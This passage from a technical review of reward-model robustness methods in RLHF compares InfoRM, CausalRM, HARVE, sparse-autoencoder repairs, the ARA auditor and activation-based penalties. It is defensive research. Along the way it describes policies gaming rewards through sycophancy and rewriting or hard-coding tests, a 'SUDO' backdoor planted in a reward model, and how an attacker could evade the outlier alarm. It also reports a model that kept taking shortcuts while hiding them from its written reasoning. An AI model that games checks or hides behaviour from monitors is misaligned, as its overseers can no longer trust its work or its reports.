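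GPT-4 compared policies trained with InfoRM but no distance penalty against policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. The table omits ties.

| Language model | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost | Harmlessness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 64.4% / 9.9% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 70.5% / 9.1% | 37.6% / 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 62.1% / 14.7% | 29.7% / 37.8% |
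| Llama 3, 8 billion | 63.1% / 12.1% | 25.1% / 27.3% |

On helpfulness, policies trained with InfoRM easily beat those trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. On harmlessness, the ordinary reward model with its KL penalty did about as well and sometimes better, so compression did not replace a constraint on the policy. With the distance penalty as that constraint, the Qwen policy won 33.9 percent of harmlessness comparisons against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model and KL penalty, and lost 27.1 percent. On Llama 2, the policy with the distance penalty also beat one that combined InfoRM with a KL penalty, by 57.0 to 13.0 percent on helpfulness and by 30.0 to 24.2 percent on harmlessness.

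The distance can also be used to flag unusual responses. If the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution in the compressed space, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution. InfoRM flags a response when fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would be expected to lie as far away. The share of flagged responses, which the paper calls the Mahalanobis outlier probability, indicates when to stop training. In 128 dimensions, the starting policy's squared distances average 128, and the threshold for flagging is about 168.

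An attacker who knew about this alarm could raise the score considerably without triggering it. Suppose for simplicity that the score is a linear function of position. A response that scores $t$ standard deviations above average, and is typical in the other 127 dimensions, has a squared distance of about $127+t^2$, so it crosses the threshold only when $t$ exceeds 6.4. Ordinary policies presumably trigger the alarm because they deviate in many directions at once. A search that raised the score while keeping the distance small might not trigger it.

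### Splitting the hidden state into causal and non-causal parts

CausalRM adds a second compressed representation, which the reward head has no access to. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, designed the method to counter shortcuts, such as length or flattery, that the developer has not identified in advance. The method starts from the last-layer hidden state $h$ at the final token and has four steps.

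1. An encoder like InfoRM's converts $h$ into a causal part $z^{c}$ with 128 dimensions and a non-causal part $z^{n}$ with 512.
2. A linear reward head computes the score from $z^{c}$ alone.
3. A decoder reconstructs $h$ from both parts together, which prevents the encoder from discarding most of the information.
4. A second head, the adversarial head, tries to predict the human preference from $z^{n}$.

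A gradient reversal layer sits between $z^{n}$ and the adversarial head. It passes values forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. The same training step therefore makes the head better at predicting preferences and makes the encoder remove whatever helped it. The encoder minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{BT}}(z^{c})+0.001\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(z^{c})+\mathrm{KL}(z^{n})\big]+0.001\,\|h-\hat h\|^2-0.05\,L_{\mathrm{adv}}(z^{n})$$

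where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversarial head's own Bradley–Terry loss. If $z^{n}$ contains nothing about the preference, the head can only guess.

This loss does not ensure that the "causal" and "non-causal" parts match their names. The adversarial head removes from $z^{n}$ anything that predicts the labels, and the reward head never reads $z^{n}$. If length predicts the labels in the training data, the adversarial head pushes it out of $z^{n}$, and the reconstruction term then favours storing it in $z^{c}$, where it can affect the score. Only the compression of $z^{c}$ works against this, and it doesn't distinguish shortcuts from good reasons either. Yang, Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is recoverable under certain conditions on the data, but acknowledge that recovering true causes from observed preferences remains an open problem in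 general.

The measured results are better than one would expect from this argument. In one test, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" was put before 80 percent of the chosen responses and 20 percent of the rejected ones, to give the reward model a shortcut to learn. On test data where 30 percent of both kinds carried the phrase, the ordinary reward model was 59.2 percent accurate, 11.4 points below the same model trained on clean data. InfoRM lost 4.0 points, while CausalRM lost 1.7 and scored 70.6 percent. Without the adversarial head, CausalRM scored 67.3 percent.

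The length test gave a similar result. Yang, Yang and colleagues sorted correct mathematical solutions by length and measured how much the average normalised score varied between length groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.13 without the adversarial head. In a separate check, changing a solution's final answer moved CausalRM's score more than the other reward models' scores, so CausalRM had not just become less sensitive to everything. It is still unclear why the adversarial head helps. It may act as a general regulariser instead of separating causes from shortcuts.

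Compression contributed at least as much. Removing both KL terms lowered accuracy in the planted-phrase test to 46.0 percent, worse than both guessing and the ordinary reward model.

The same study reran InfoRM as a baseline. For mathematics, the table shows how accurately each 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked pairs of solutions, and how often a policy trained against it with PPO reached the right final answer. GoalRM is an earlier method that shapes the hidden states with a contrastive loss.

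| Reward model | Ranking, familiar problem sets | Ranking, unfamiliar sets | Policy, familiar sets | Policy, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 83.0% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

InfoRM ranked solutions almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with it ended far less accurate than it started, and its predicted reward diverged from true accuracy. Yang, Yang and colleagues found that the policy had begun to write truncated solutions without the required box around the final answer, so many of its outputs contained no answer that could be extracted for evaluation.

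The rerun doesn't show that the information bottleneck is unsuitable for mathematics. Yang, Yang and colleagues used InfoRM's recommended settings, including a compression weight of 0.1, and don't mention the distance penalty. They gave CausalRM a compression weight of 0.001, and in their sensitivity test its accuracy fell even at 0.01. If both programs scale the term alike, compression was weighted a hundred times more heavily in InfoRM, perhaps enough to discard information about whether a solution was complete. The results for CausalRM without the split are identical to InfoRM's, so the apparent benefit of splitting the hidden state may partly come from weaker compression.

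In dialogue, InfoRM did not collapse. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the judge, CausalRM's policy beat InfoRM's in 45.5 percent of comparisons on familiar prompts and lost in 16.9 percent. Against the ordinary reward model's policy, it won 54.8 percent and lost 12.1 percent.

### Prior knowledge, cost and exposure to attack

None of the four methods requires the developer to name the flaw. This is their main advantage over the penalty of Wang and colleagues, which sorts responses by a chosen property such as length. When Yang, Yang and colleagues reran that penalty with the planted phrase as the chosen property, its accuracy was 67.1 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for CausalRM.

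| Method | What the developer needs beforehand | Extra cost | Hardest published test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | The original language-model head | A text loss on chosen responses | PPO without a KL penalty |
| Sum-to-zero | One penalty weight | Almost none | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
| InfoRM | For the distance, responses from the starting policy | A small encoder, plus a distance for each response | PPO with four language models |
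| CausalRM | Several loss weights to balance | 6.5 hours of training instead of 6.2 | PPO and a planted phrase |

All four need little compute compared with Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training, which needs a new attacking policy in every round. GRM also needs less compute than an ensemble, and its imitation version doesn't need a second copy of the language model in memory.

The published tests use ordinary policy training, fixed test sets and planted biases. None searches for adversarial outputs, as Tamber and colleagues and Bukharin and colleagues did. GRM's PPO runs come closest, because no KL penalty limited how far the policy could move in pursuit of reward. But they lasted for one pass over 20,000 prompts and started from fluent text, so they provide little evidence of how GRM would score the gibberish strings that fooled leading reward models.

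Robustness to ordinary policy training may not carry over to adversarial attacks. GRM's text loss, the sum-to-zero penalty and CausalRM's adversarial head act only while the reward model is learning, and only on responses in its training set. They don't directly control the hidden states of responses unlike those in the training set. InfoRM's distance, by contrast, can be computed for each new response while the policy trains. It might well expose gibberish that lands far from the starting policy's responses, but a fair test would let the attacker raise the score while keeping the distance small.

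The four methods can't yet be ranked. Hong and colleagues compared their penalty with other loss functions but not with GRM, and the CausalRM experiments included InfoRM but neither of the other two. The studies also used different data, base models and measures of true quality. A developer could start with GRM when preference data is scarce, since its advantage was largest there, and should run a short policy training test before relying on InfoRM outside dialogue.

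## Correcting or supervising a trained reward model through its activations

GRM and the other training constraints don't help a developer who has downloaded a finished reward model, or who discovers a flaw after training. That developer can still work with the model's activations. They can change how the reward head maps the hidden state to a score, or adjust the score using internal features linked to a known weakness. They can also train a second network that takes the hidden state as input during policy training and lowers the reward of suspicious responses.

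All of these methods leave the body of the reward model unchanged, but they require examples of the flaw or a way to generate them.

### Removing known exploits from the reward head

*HARVE* leaves the hidden states alone and edits the weights $w$ of a linear reward head. For each known exploit $k$, the method takes pairs of one sound and one hacked response, and keeps the set $F_k$ of pairs in which the reward model prefers the hacked one. It then adds up the shifts between their hidden states and scales the result to length 1:

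$$v_k=\frac{\sum_{i\in F_k}\big(h_i^{\text{hacked}}-h_i^{\text{sound}}\big)}{\big\|\sum_{i\in F_k}\big(h_i^{\text{hacked}}-h_i^{\text{sound}}\big)\big\|}$$

The method repeats this for the three or four exploits that fool the model most often. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the resulting directions, then $P=UU^\top$ projects onto that subspace, and the edited head is

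$$w'=w-\alpha P w$$

The edit needs no gradient steps and adds nothing to the cost of scoring.

Since each $v_k$ lies in the subspace, $w'\cdot v_k=(1-\alpha)\,w\cdot v_k$. On the pairs used to compute the direction, setting $\alpha=1$ therefore reduces the hacked responses' average lead to zero. With $\alpha=1.25$, they score lower on average, by a quarter of their original lead. HARVE tunes $\alpha$ separately for each model on held-out pairs, and every chosen value was above 1.

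So in practice the edit makes the head penalise the exploit rather than just ignore it. With $\alpha=2.5$, the highest value chosen, the head penalises movement in the exploit's direction 1.5 times as strongly as it used to reward it. For hedge stripping, an exploit that deletes words such as "likely" and "generally" from legal advice, a policy might then earn reward by hedging everything. The experiments did not test for this.

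The exploits come from RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of sound and hacked answers covering 13 patterns. Eight patterns concern law, policy and compliance, such as invented court cases, a missing element of a legal test, or a disclaimer in place of an answer. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers average 1 percent longer than the sound ones, so a preference for length can't explain much of the outcome. The other five patterns come from an older benchmark, LLMBar, and include polished answers to a slightly different question.

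HARVE used 157 of the legal pairs to find the directions and 79 to choose $\alpha$. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the sound response in the remaining 967 pairs, before and after the edit. The last column gives accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench.

| Reward model | $\alpha$ | Targeted patterns | Other patterns | RM-Bench, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% | 56.9% → 62.0% |
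| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% | 59.6% → 59.5% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
| RM-Mistral, 7 billion | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3, 8 billion | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% | 50.5% → 54.4% |
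| Skywork-Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 62.7% → 63.8% |

The gain on targeted patterns averages 24 points, although the paper's text reports 21.1. On the other patterns, the average gain is only 1 point, and accuracy fell for three of the eight models, although the text reports a rise for all eight.

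RM-Bench accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average, but RM-Mistral accounts for nearly half of the total gain. The test also left out RM-Bench's easy pairs. Hong and colleagues' penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs but lowered it on easy ones, so the edit may also lower accuracy on easy pairs, which this test can't detect. The average also hides some large changes. For GRM-Llama-3.2, accuracy on hard chat pairs rose from 31.8 to 64.3 percent, while accuracy on hard mathematics pairs fell from 36.2 to 28.9 percent.

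The HARVE paper compares its edit with fine-tuning each model on the same 157 pairs mixed with general preference data. The edit beat the better of two mixtures by about 17 points on targeted patterns. But the fine-tuning froze the reward head, which HARVE edits, and made fewer than 200 small updates. Training only the head on the same pairs would have been a fairer comparison.

Each direction is computed from only nine fooled pairs on average, and sometimes only three, in spaces of 1,024 to 6,144 dimensions. The paper defends using fooled pairs by showing that the resulting directions align better with the head, with an average cosine of 0.24 compared with $-0.05$ for all pairs. This isn't independent evidence, because a pair counts as fooled only if $w\cdot(h^{\text{hacked}}-h^{\text{sound}})$ is positive, which guarantees a positive cosine.

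A more informative test checked whether the directions merely capture polish. The HARVE paper estimated a style direction by contrasting long and short sound answers, and found that it had an average cosine of 0.40 with the exploit directions. Removing only the style direction from the head lowered accuracy on targeted patterns by 0.8 points on average. Removing only the rest of the exploit directions raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole exploit directions raised it by 16.7. The edit therefore does more than correct a bias toward elaborate writing.

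Its reach is still narrow. After the edit, the gap between two responses is

$$r'(x,A)-r'(x,B)=r(x,A)-r(x,B)-\alpha\,w\cdot P(h_A-h_B)$$

Editing the head does not change the advantage of an exploit that moves the hidden state at right angles to the subspace. The subspace has only three or four dimensions, so many other exploits could remain. Nobody has reported training a policy against an edited head, so it is unknown whether a policy would switch to one of them.

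### Detecting flipped preferences with a sparse autoencoder

A direction in the hidden state can mix several concepts, which makes it hard to remove one without disturbing the others. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a much longer list of features $z$, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

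ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where the second term penalises every active feature. This is intended to make each feature represent one recognisable thing.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trains autoencoders with 16,384 features on the activations of four reward models, mostly from layer 12 instead of the final layer. The paper builds on Ilyas and colleagues' idea of non-robust features and hypothesises that reward models reverse their preferences because they rely on features that predict the labels but change with the wording.

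It reverses preferences in three ways, always starting from pairs that the reward model ranks correctly:

- For paraphrases, gradients identify the five most influential positions in each response and GPT-4o rewords them, for up to 15 rounds or until the preference flips.
- Pattern injection appends a sentence such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse response and a warning to the better one.
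- The backdoor is the word "SUDO" in the prompt, which reverses the preferences of a reward model trained on data that included 10 percent poisoned examples.

On Anthropic's harmlessness data, paraphrasing flipped 41 percent of the correct rankings of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and injection flipped 36 percent. The backdoor flipped 92.5 percent of the poisoned model's correct rankings. The method assumes that people would still prefer the originally preferred response after these changes. This is doubtful for some injections, since ending a good answer with a statement that it is dangerous makes it worse.

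A small classifier detects flips from how much each feature differs between the two responses. On the Skywork model, it identified paraphrased pairs with 94.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50.9 percent for the same classifier on the original activations. Its accuracy was 93.9 percent for injection, compared with 68.9 percent on the original activations, and 92.7 percent for the poisoned model's backdoor, compared with 54.3 percent.

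Part of this large advantage may come from the order of the calculation. Both versions average over all tokens in a response, but the autoencoder applies its ReLU to each token first. One odd word can therefore activate an otherwise inactive feature, and that activation still shows after averaging. In the plain average, the same word's effect is lost among hundreds of others. The paper's extra controls, a linear probe and principal components, can't rule this out because neither applies a ReLU before averaging. Random ReLU features of the same width would be a better control.

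The detector's accuracy also fell on perturbations unlike those it was trained on, to 83.1 percent for injected sentences with new vocabulary and 72.5 percent for paraphrases written by Claude instead of GPT-4o. Because the detector compares two responses, a developer can't apply it directly in reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores one response at a time.

### Repairing the flipped preferences

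*Preference Instability in Reward Models* offers two repairs that do work on single responses. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features whose activation rises most under perturbation, and passes the altered activations on through the reward model. Residual correction leaves the activations alone and adds a learned term to the score:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+u\cdot\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z)+b$$

Training pushes the corrected scores of perturbed pairs back into the right order and penalises any correction to clean ones.

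The table gives results for the poisoned reward model on the harmlessness data. In each cell, the first figure is the share of clean pairs that stayed correct and the second is the share of flipped pairs that the method repaired. A method that changed nothing would score 100 and 0.

| Repair | Paraphrase | Injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, selected features | 84.8% / 35.4% | 82.5% / 50.4% | 95.6% / 95.1% |
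| Steering, random features | 86.7% / 34.8% | 83.2% / 27.0% | 95.8% / 14.1% |
| Correction from autoencoder features | 98.1% / 26.6% | 95.6% / 92.0% | 97.7% / 21.3% |
| Correction from original activations | 94.9% / 18.6% | 94.9% / 74.9% | 96.6% / 14.0% |

The backdoor result for steering is impressive because random features repaired so few pairs. For paraphrases, the selected features did about as well as random ones, probably because the paraphrase search stops as soon as the preference flips, which leaves the two scores almost tied. Almost any disturbance then flips some pairs back, and symmetric random noise could repair up to half of them. Repair rates of 27 to 35 percent are therefore not evidence that the method has found what went wrong.

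Steering also damages ordinary rankings, and steering random features does about as much damage as steering selected ones. The cause may be that the imperfect reconstruction $\hat h$ replaces the original activations. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model, steering lowered RewardBench 2 accuracy from 83.0 to about 60 percent. Residual correction left accuracy almost unchanged.

Whether a repair is worthwhile depends on how common the perturbation is. On the Skywork model, residual correction against injection broke 3.9 percent of clean pairs and repaired 81.3 percent of flipped ones, so it repairs more pairs than it breaks if more than about 1 pair in 22 has been flipped. Against paraphrases it broke 6.2 percent and repaired 20.5 percent, so flipped pairs would have to make up nearly a quarter of the total. Both thresholds count only pairs that the model ranked correctly before any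 perturbation. The repair rate for injection fell from 81.3 to 68.7 percent when the injected sentences were new.

None of these tests involved policy training. The paper proposes monitoring unstable features while a policy trains as future work.

### An auditor that controls the reward

HARVE and the autoencoder repairs cover exploits the developer can already give examples of. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead train a policy to find the exploits and a detector to recognise them. Their method, ARA, has two stages and keeps the reward model frozen in both.

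In the first stage, a policy called the hacker trains against the reward model while a network called the auditor reads the hidden state that feeds the reward head. The auditor outputs $A$, its estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. The hacker earns

$$r(x,y)+0.5\log A(h)$$

minus a KL penalty, so it looks for responses that score well and also pass the auditor. The auditor in turn trains on the hacker's latest responses and on a store of up to 1,000 earlier ones that it found hard to detect.

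The examples of genuine responses are the preferred responses in the original comparisons. Choosing the examples of exploits is harder, since some high-scoring responses from the hacker are simply good. Let $u_x$ be the unit vector from the rejected response's hidden state to the preferred one's, and $\Delta h$ the shift from the rejected response to the hacker's. ARA calculates

$$C=\frac{u_x\cdot\Delta h}{\|\Delta h\|},\qquad G=\max\left(0,\frac{r_{\text{hacker}}-r_{\text{preferred}}}{|r_{\text{preferred}}-r_{\text{rejected}}|}\right),\qquad S=(1-C)\,G$$

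and uses responses with a high $S$ as exploits. Suppose that the rejected, preferred and hacker's responses score 0, 1 and 3, so $G=2$. If the hacker's response lies in nearly the same direction as the preferred one, with $C=0.9$, then $S=0.2$. If it reached that score by another route, with $C=0.2$, then $S=1.6$.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a new policy on the reward

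$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=r(x,y)\,A(h)^{\gamma}$$

with $\gamma=2$ for sycophancy and length, and $\gamma=3$ for code. Among high-scoring responses, the auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine ones and 0.21 for exploits. At $\gamma=2$, a response with confidence 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward and one with confidence 0.21 keeps about 4 percent. InfoRM's distance also flags responses during policy training, but it responds to anything unusual, whereas the auditor learns from exploits that worked.

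The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is the share of correct answers that the policy abandons when the user disagrees. Code gaming is the share of programs that cheat on visible tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected output. The last column is the share of programs that pass hidden tests. ODIN is an earlier method that splits the reward between two heads.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length, tokens | Code gaming | Hidden tests passed |
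|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Reward model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
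| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA brought sycophancy close to the level of the starting policy and kept almost all the helpfulness that PPO had added. Code gaming fell by two thirds, though it was still nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning. Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 gave similar results. Training took about 72 hours on eight Nvidia A40 chips.

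The retrained reward model is the most useful comparison because it learned from the same hacker. Its policy gamed the tests 32.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent for ARA. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the auditor's constant presence, since a policy can find a way around a reward model that was repaired only once. But the comparison favours ARA, because its auditor learned from a hacker that kept adapting, while the retrained reward model never faced a new attack. Bukharin and colleagues, by contrast, ran new attacks on each retrained model.

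### What the auditor detects

The vector $u_x$ helps choose the auditor's training examples, so the auditor might have learned only to measure alignment with $u_x$. Beigi and colleagues tested this by changing how they chose the examples. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the auditor rates a randomly chosen genuine response as more trustworthy than a randomly chosen exploit. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

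| Detector | Ordinary test | Test with the alignment reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with $u_x$ alone | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Auditor, examples chosen by $C$ | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Auditor, examples chosen by $G$ | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Auditor, examples chosen by $S$ | 0.82 | 0.79 |

In the reversed test, the genuine responses had low alignment with $u_x$ and the exploits had high alignment. The full auditor's performance barely dropped, so it had learned something other than this alignment. The simple rule $G$, which only requires a response to outscore the preferred one, does nearly as well as the full formula. A policy trained with the simpler auditor gamed 21.7 percent of tests, compared with 18.4 percent for the full version.

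Even with these controls, an auditor could score well by recognising the source of the text, because the genuine examples come from a dataset and the exploits come from the hacker. The auditor can't have relied on this entirely, because the policies trained under it became much more helpful, and an auditor that flagged all policy text would have suppressed the reward for that improvement. But the confound could inflate the detection figures.

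Those figures are hard to reconcile. For sycophancy, the paper reports error rates of 6.8 percent on one class and 8.6 percent on the other. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least $0.932\times0.914=0.85$, but the reported AUC is 0.82. The gap is wider for length and code. The two sets of figures presumably come from different test responses, and a developer should expect the worse set to be closer to the detector's performance during policy training.

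Exploits and defences both carried over to tasks they were not trained on. Training a hacker only to game code raised sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training one only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. An auditor trained on length bias lowered sycophancy from 72.4 to 42.1 percent, and one trained on sycophancy shortened summaries from 347 to 178 tokens.

The evidence for transfer to and from code is weaker than it first appears. The auditor trained on sycophancy lowered code gaming from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, and the one trained on length lowered it to 51.6 percent. The starting figures match those for Llama 2, and a KL penalty alone brought that model to 47.9 percent. Since ARA's second stage includes a KL penalty, the penalty may account for the entire reduction. The auditors' AUC on code, between 0.55 and 0.58, supports this explanation. An auditor apparently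 protects against exploits that resemble those it was trained on, so a developer would need to train a hacker for each kind of task.

### Negative scores and the multiplication

Multiplying the reward by the auditor's confidence, raised to the power $\gamma$, works as intended only when the reward is positive. For example, if an honest but weak answer scores $-1$ with confidence 0.9, and an exploit scores $-4$ with confidence 0.1, then with $\gamma=2$ their gated rewards are $-0.81$ and $-0.04$. The exploit now ranks above the honest answer, because low confidence raises a negative reward by moving it closer to zero.

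Beigi and colleagues don't discuss this case. Their high-scoring responses average about 0.9, so they may have rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1, which would avoid the problem. Other developers can't assume their scores fall in that range, since a Bradley–Terry score has an arbitrary zero point and can be negative.

Adding a constant to every score before multiplying solves the sign problem, but if the constant is too large, small errors by the auditor outweigh real differences in quality. With 5 added, the honest answer scores 3.24 and the exploit 0.01. With 100 added, a drop in the auditor's confidence from 0.90 to 0.89 lowers the honest answer's score by 1.8 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size between two responses means that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 85 percent of the time.

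An additive penalty such as $r+\lambda\log A$ avoids both problems, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between responses. ARA uses this form for the hacker, but Beigi and colleagues don't report using it to train the final policy.

### How long a frozen auditor lasts

Once the auditor adjusts the reward, the policy also optimises against the auditor. The product $r A^\gamma$ is a new learned reward with its own errors, and the policy can raise it by improving the response, by exploiting reward model errors that the auditor does not detect, or by exploiting errors in both models.

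Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor will remain effective because the hacker was trying to evade it, whereas ordinary policy training applies milder pressure. Their own settings cast doubt on whether the pressure is milder. For a response with a reward of 0.9, raising the auditor's confidence from 0.2 to 0.9 increased the hacker's training objective by $0.5\log(0.9/0.2)=0.75$. With $\gamma=2$, the same change increases the policy's by $0.9\,(0.81-0.04)=0.69$. The policy's KL penalty is also half as strong as the hacker's, which lets it move further, although its learning rate is half as high.

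The policy also has the advantage that its opponent no longer adapts, as was true of the frozen reward models that Ibarz and colleagues' agents exploited. Training a hacker directly on the gated reward gives a further hint that it can be exploited. This hacker's yield of verified exploits was still 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the usual hacker, even though the auditor was still learning at the time.

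True performance kept rising or stayed close to the reward throughout ARA's published runs, which is good evidence that it would do the same in runs of similar length. For longer runs, the cautious choice is to resume training the hacker and auditor against each other at intervals, but this gives up the stable reward that freezing provides.

Training against any detector also risks teaching the policy to hide the behaviour and keep doing it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly less often, but it took more of them without mentioning them. They give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

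ARA's auditor reads the reward model's hidden state for the response itself, whereas the detector in that case reads written reasoning. A model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning and still take it. With ARA, the policy can't change how the frozen reward model represents a given text, so to escape detection it has to write a different response that still scores highly, and some exploits won't survive that change.

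In other cases, the auditor's confidence may rise while quality falls, just as mentions of shortcuts fell at Google while unmentioned shortcuts became more common. In both situations, training removes the detector's value as independent evidence. A developer who includes an auditor in the reward should therefore judge the result by another measure, such as human ratings or a second detector that never influenced training.

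### Reading the policy's hidden states instead

A related method applies the penalty to activations inside the policy. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave small language models programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the tests that determined their reward. The reward came from running code, so the experiment used no learned reward model. The models first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then attempted honest solutions, and went back to rewriting the tests when honest solutions earned too little.

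To detect cheating, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences about taking or refusing a shortcut, none of them about programming. They averaged the difference in the model's activations over 60 pairs to get a direction, and checked it on the other 20. Projecting an attempt's activations onto this direction separated cheating from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less well.

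Their method, advantage modification, standardises these shortcut scores within a group of attempts to give $z$, and changes the reward of every attempt above the average:

$$r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)\quad\text{if } z>0$$

Wu and Tang's "discount" makes every affected reward negative at their setting of $\alpha=2$, because $\sigma(z)$ exceeds 0.5 whenever $z$ is positive. A successful cheat normally earns 3.5, but at $z=1$ it earns $-1.6$. At $\alpha=1$, rewards can't go below zero. This difference probably explains why raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 2 lowered the cheating rate of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini from 84.0 to 24.9 percent.

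Without a penalty, that model cheated 99.9 percent of the time and solved 1.2 percent of test problems honestly. With the penalty, it solved 12.0 percent honestly, close to the 15.2 percent solved by a model that never had access to the tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, the penalty reduced cheating from 78.9 to 15.1 percent. A penalty based on Claude Haiku 4.5's reading of each attempt had much of the same effect, with cheating rates of 31.6 and 23.6 percent for the two models.

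According to the paper, the score comes from the last token of the prompt, but all attempts at one problem share the same prompt and would get the same score. The method presumably reads a token from the attempt itself, but anyone reproducing it should check the code.

Advantage modification is closer to the Google case than ARA is, because the activations come from the network being trained. The policy could learn to represent a shortcut differently while still using it. Wu and Tang found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, with cosines of at least 0.99, but they report this only for models trained without the penalty, where training did not favour changing the direction.

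R2M, the method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, passes the policy's hidden states to the reward model to help it adapt as the policy changes. An attention layer combines the policy's last-layer states with the reward model's final state, and the reward head scores the result. After each policy update, R2M trains only this layer and the head. It trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, treating the higher-scoring one as preferred.

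These labels come from the reward model, so they can't correct a confident error. If an exploit gets the highest score in its group, the update widens its lead over the other responses. R2M still improved results in ordinary training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy won 34.5 percent of AlpacaEval 2 comparisons after correction for length, up from 28.4 percent with a frozen reward model, and wrote shorter answers. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. When random noise replaced the policy's hidden states, the policy won only 25.4 percent, so those states carry useful information.

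The main R2M experiments include no deliberate attack, and the design gives an attacker a new way to raise the reward. Unlike an ordinary reward model, R2M uses the policy's activations as well as its text, so the same text can earn a different reward if the activations change. Reinforcement learning might therefore find internal states that raise the score without improving the response.

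## How to test whether a defence works

Researchers have mostly tested defences for reward models against ordinary policy training, fixed sets of altered texts, or the same attack that produced the defence's training data. A defence can pass all of these tests and still have flaws that a longer or different search would find.

### Why a test without failures proves little

Suppose a developer inspects 100 responses from a policy and finds no exploit. If exploits made up a share $p$ of all responses, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{100}$, which stays above 5 percent until $p$ reaches 2.95 percent. The true rate could therefore still be near 3 percent. In general, finding no exploit in $n$ responses rules out only rates above about $3/n$, at 95 percent confidence.

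A policy generates far more than 100 responses during training. With 64 prompts per step, 8 responses per prompt and 1,000 steps, it generates 512,000. If 0.1 percent of those are exploits, the policy produces about 512 of them, while a check of 100 responses has only a 10 percent chance of including at least one. Tamber and colleagues trained at a similar scale, with 512 responses per step for about 640 steps, or roughly 330,000 responses per run.

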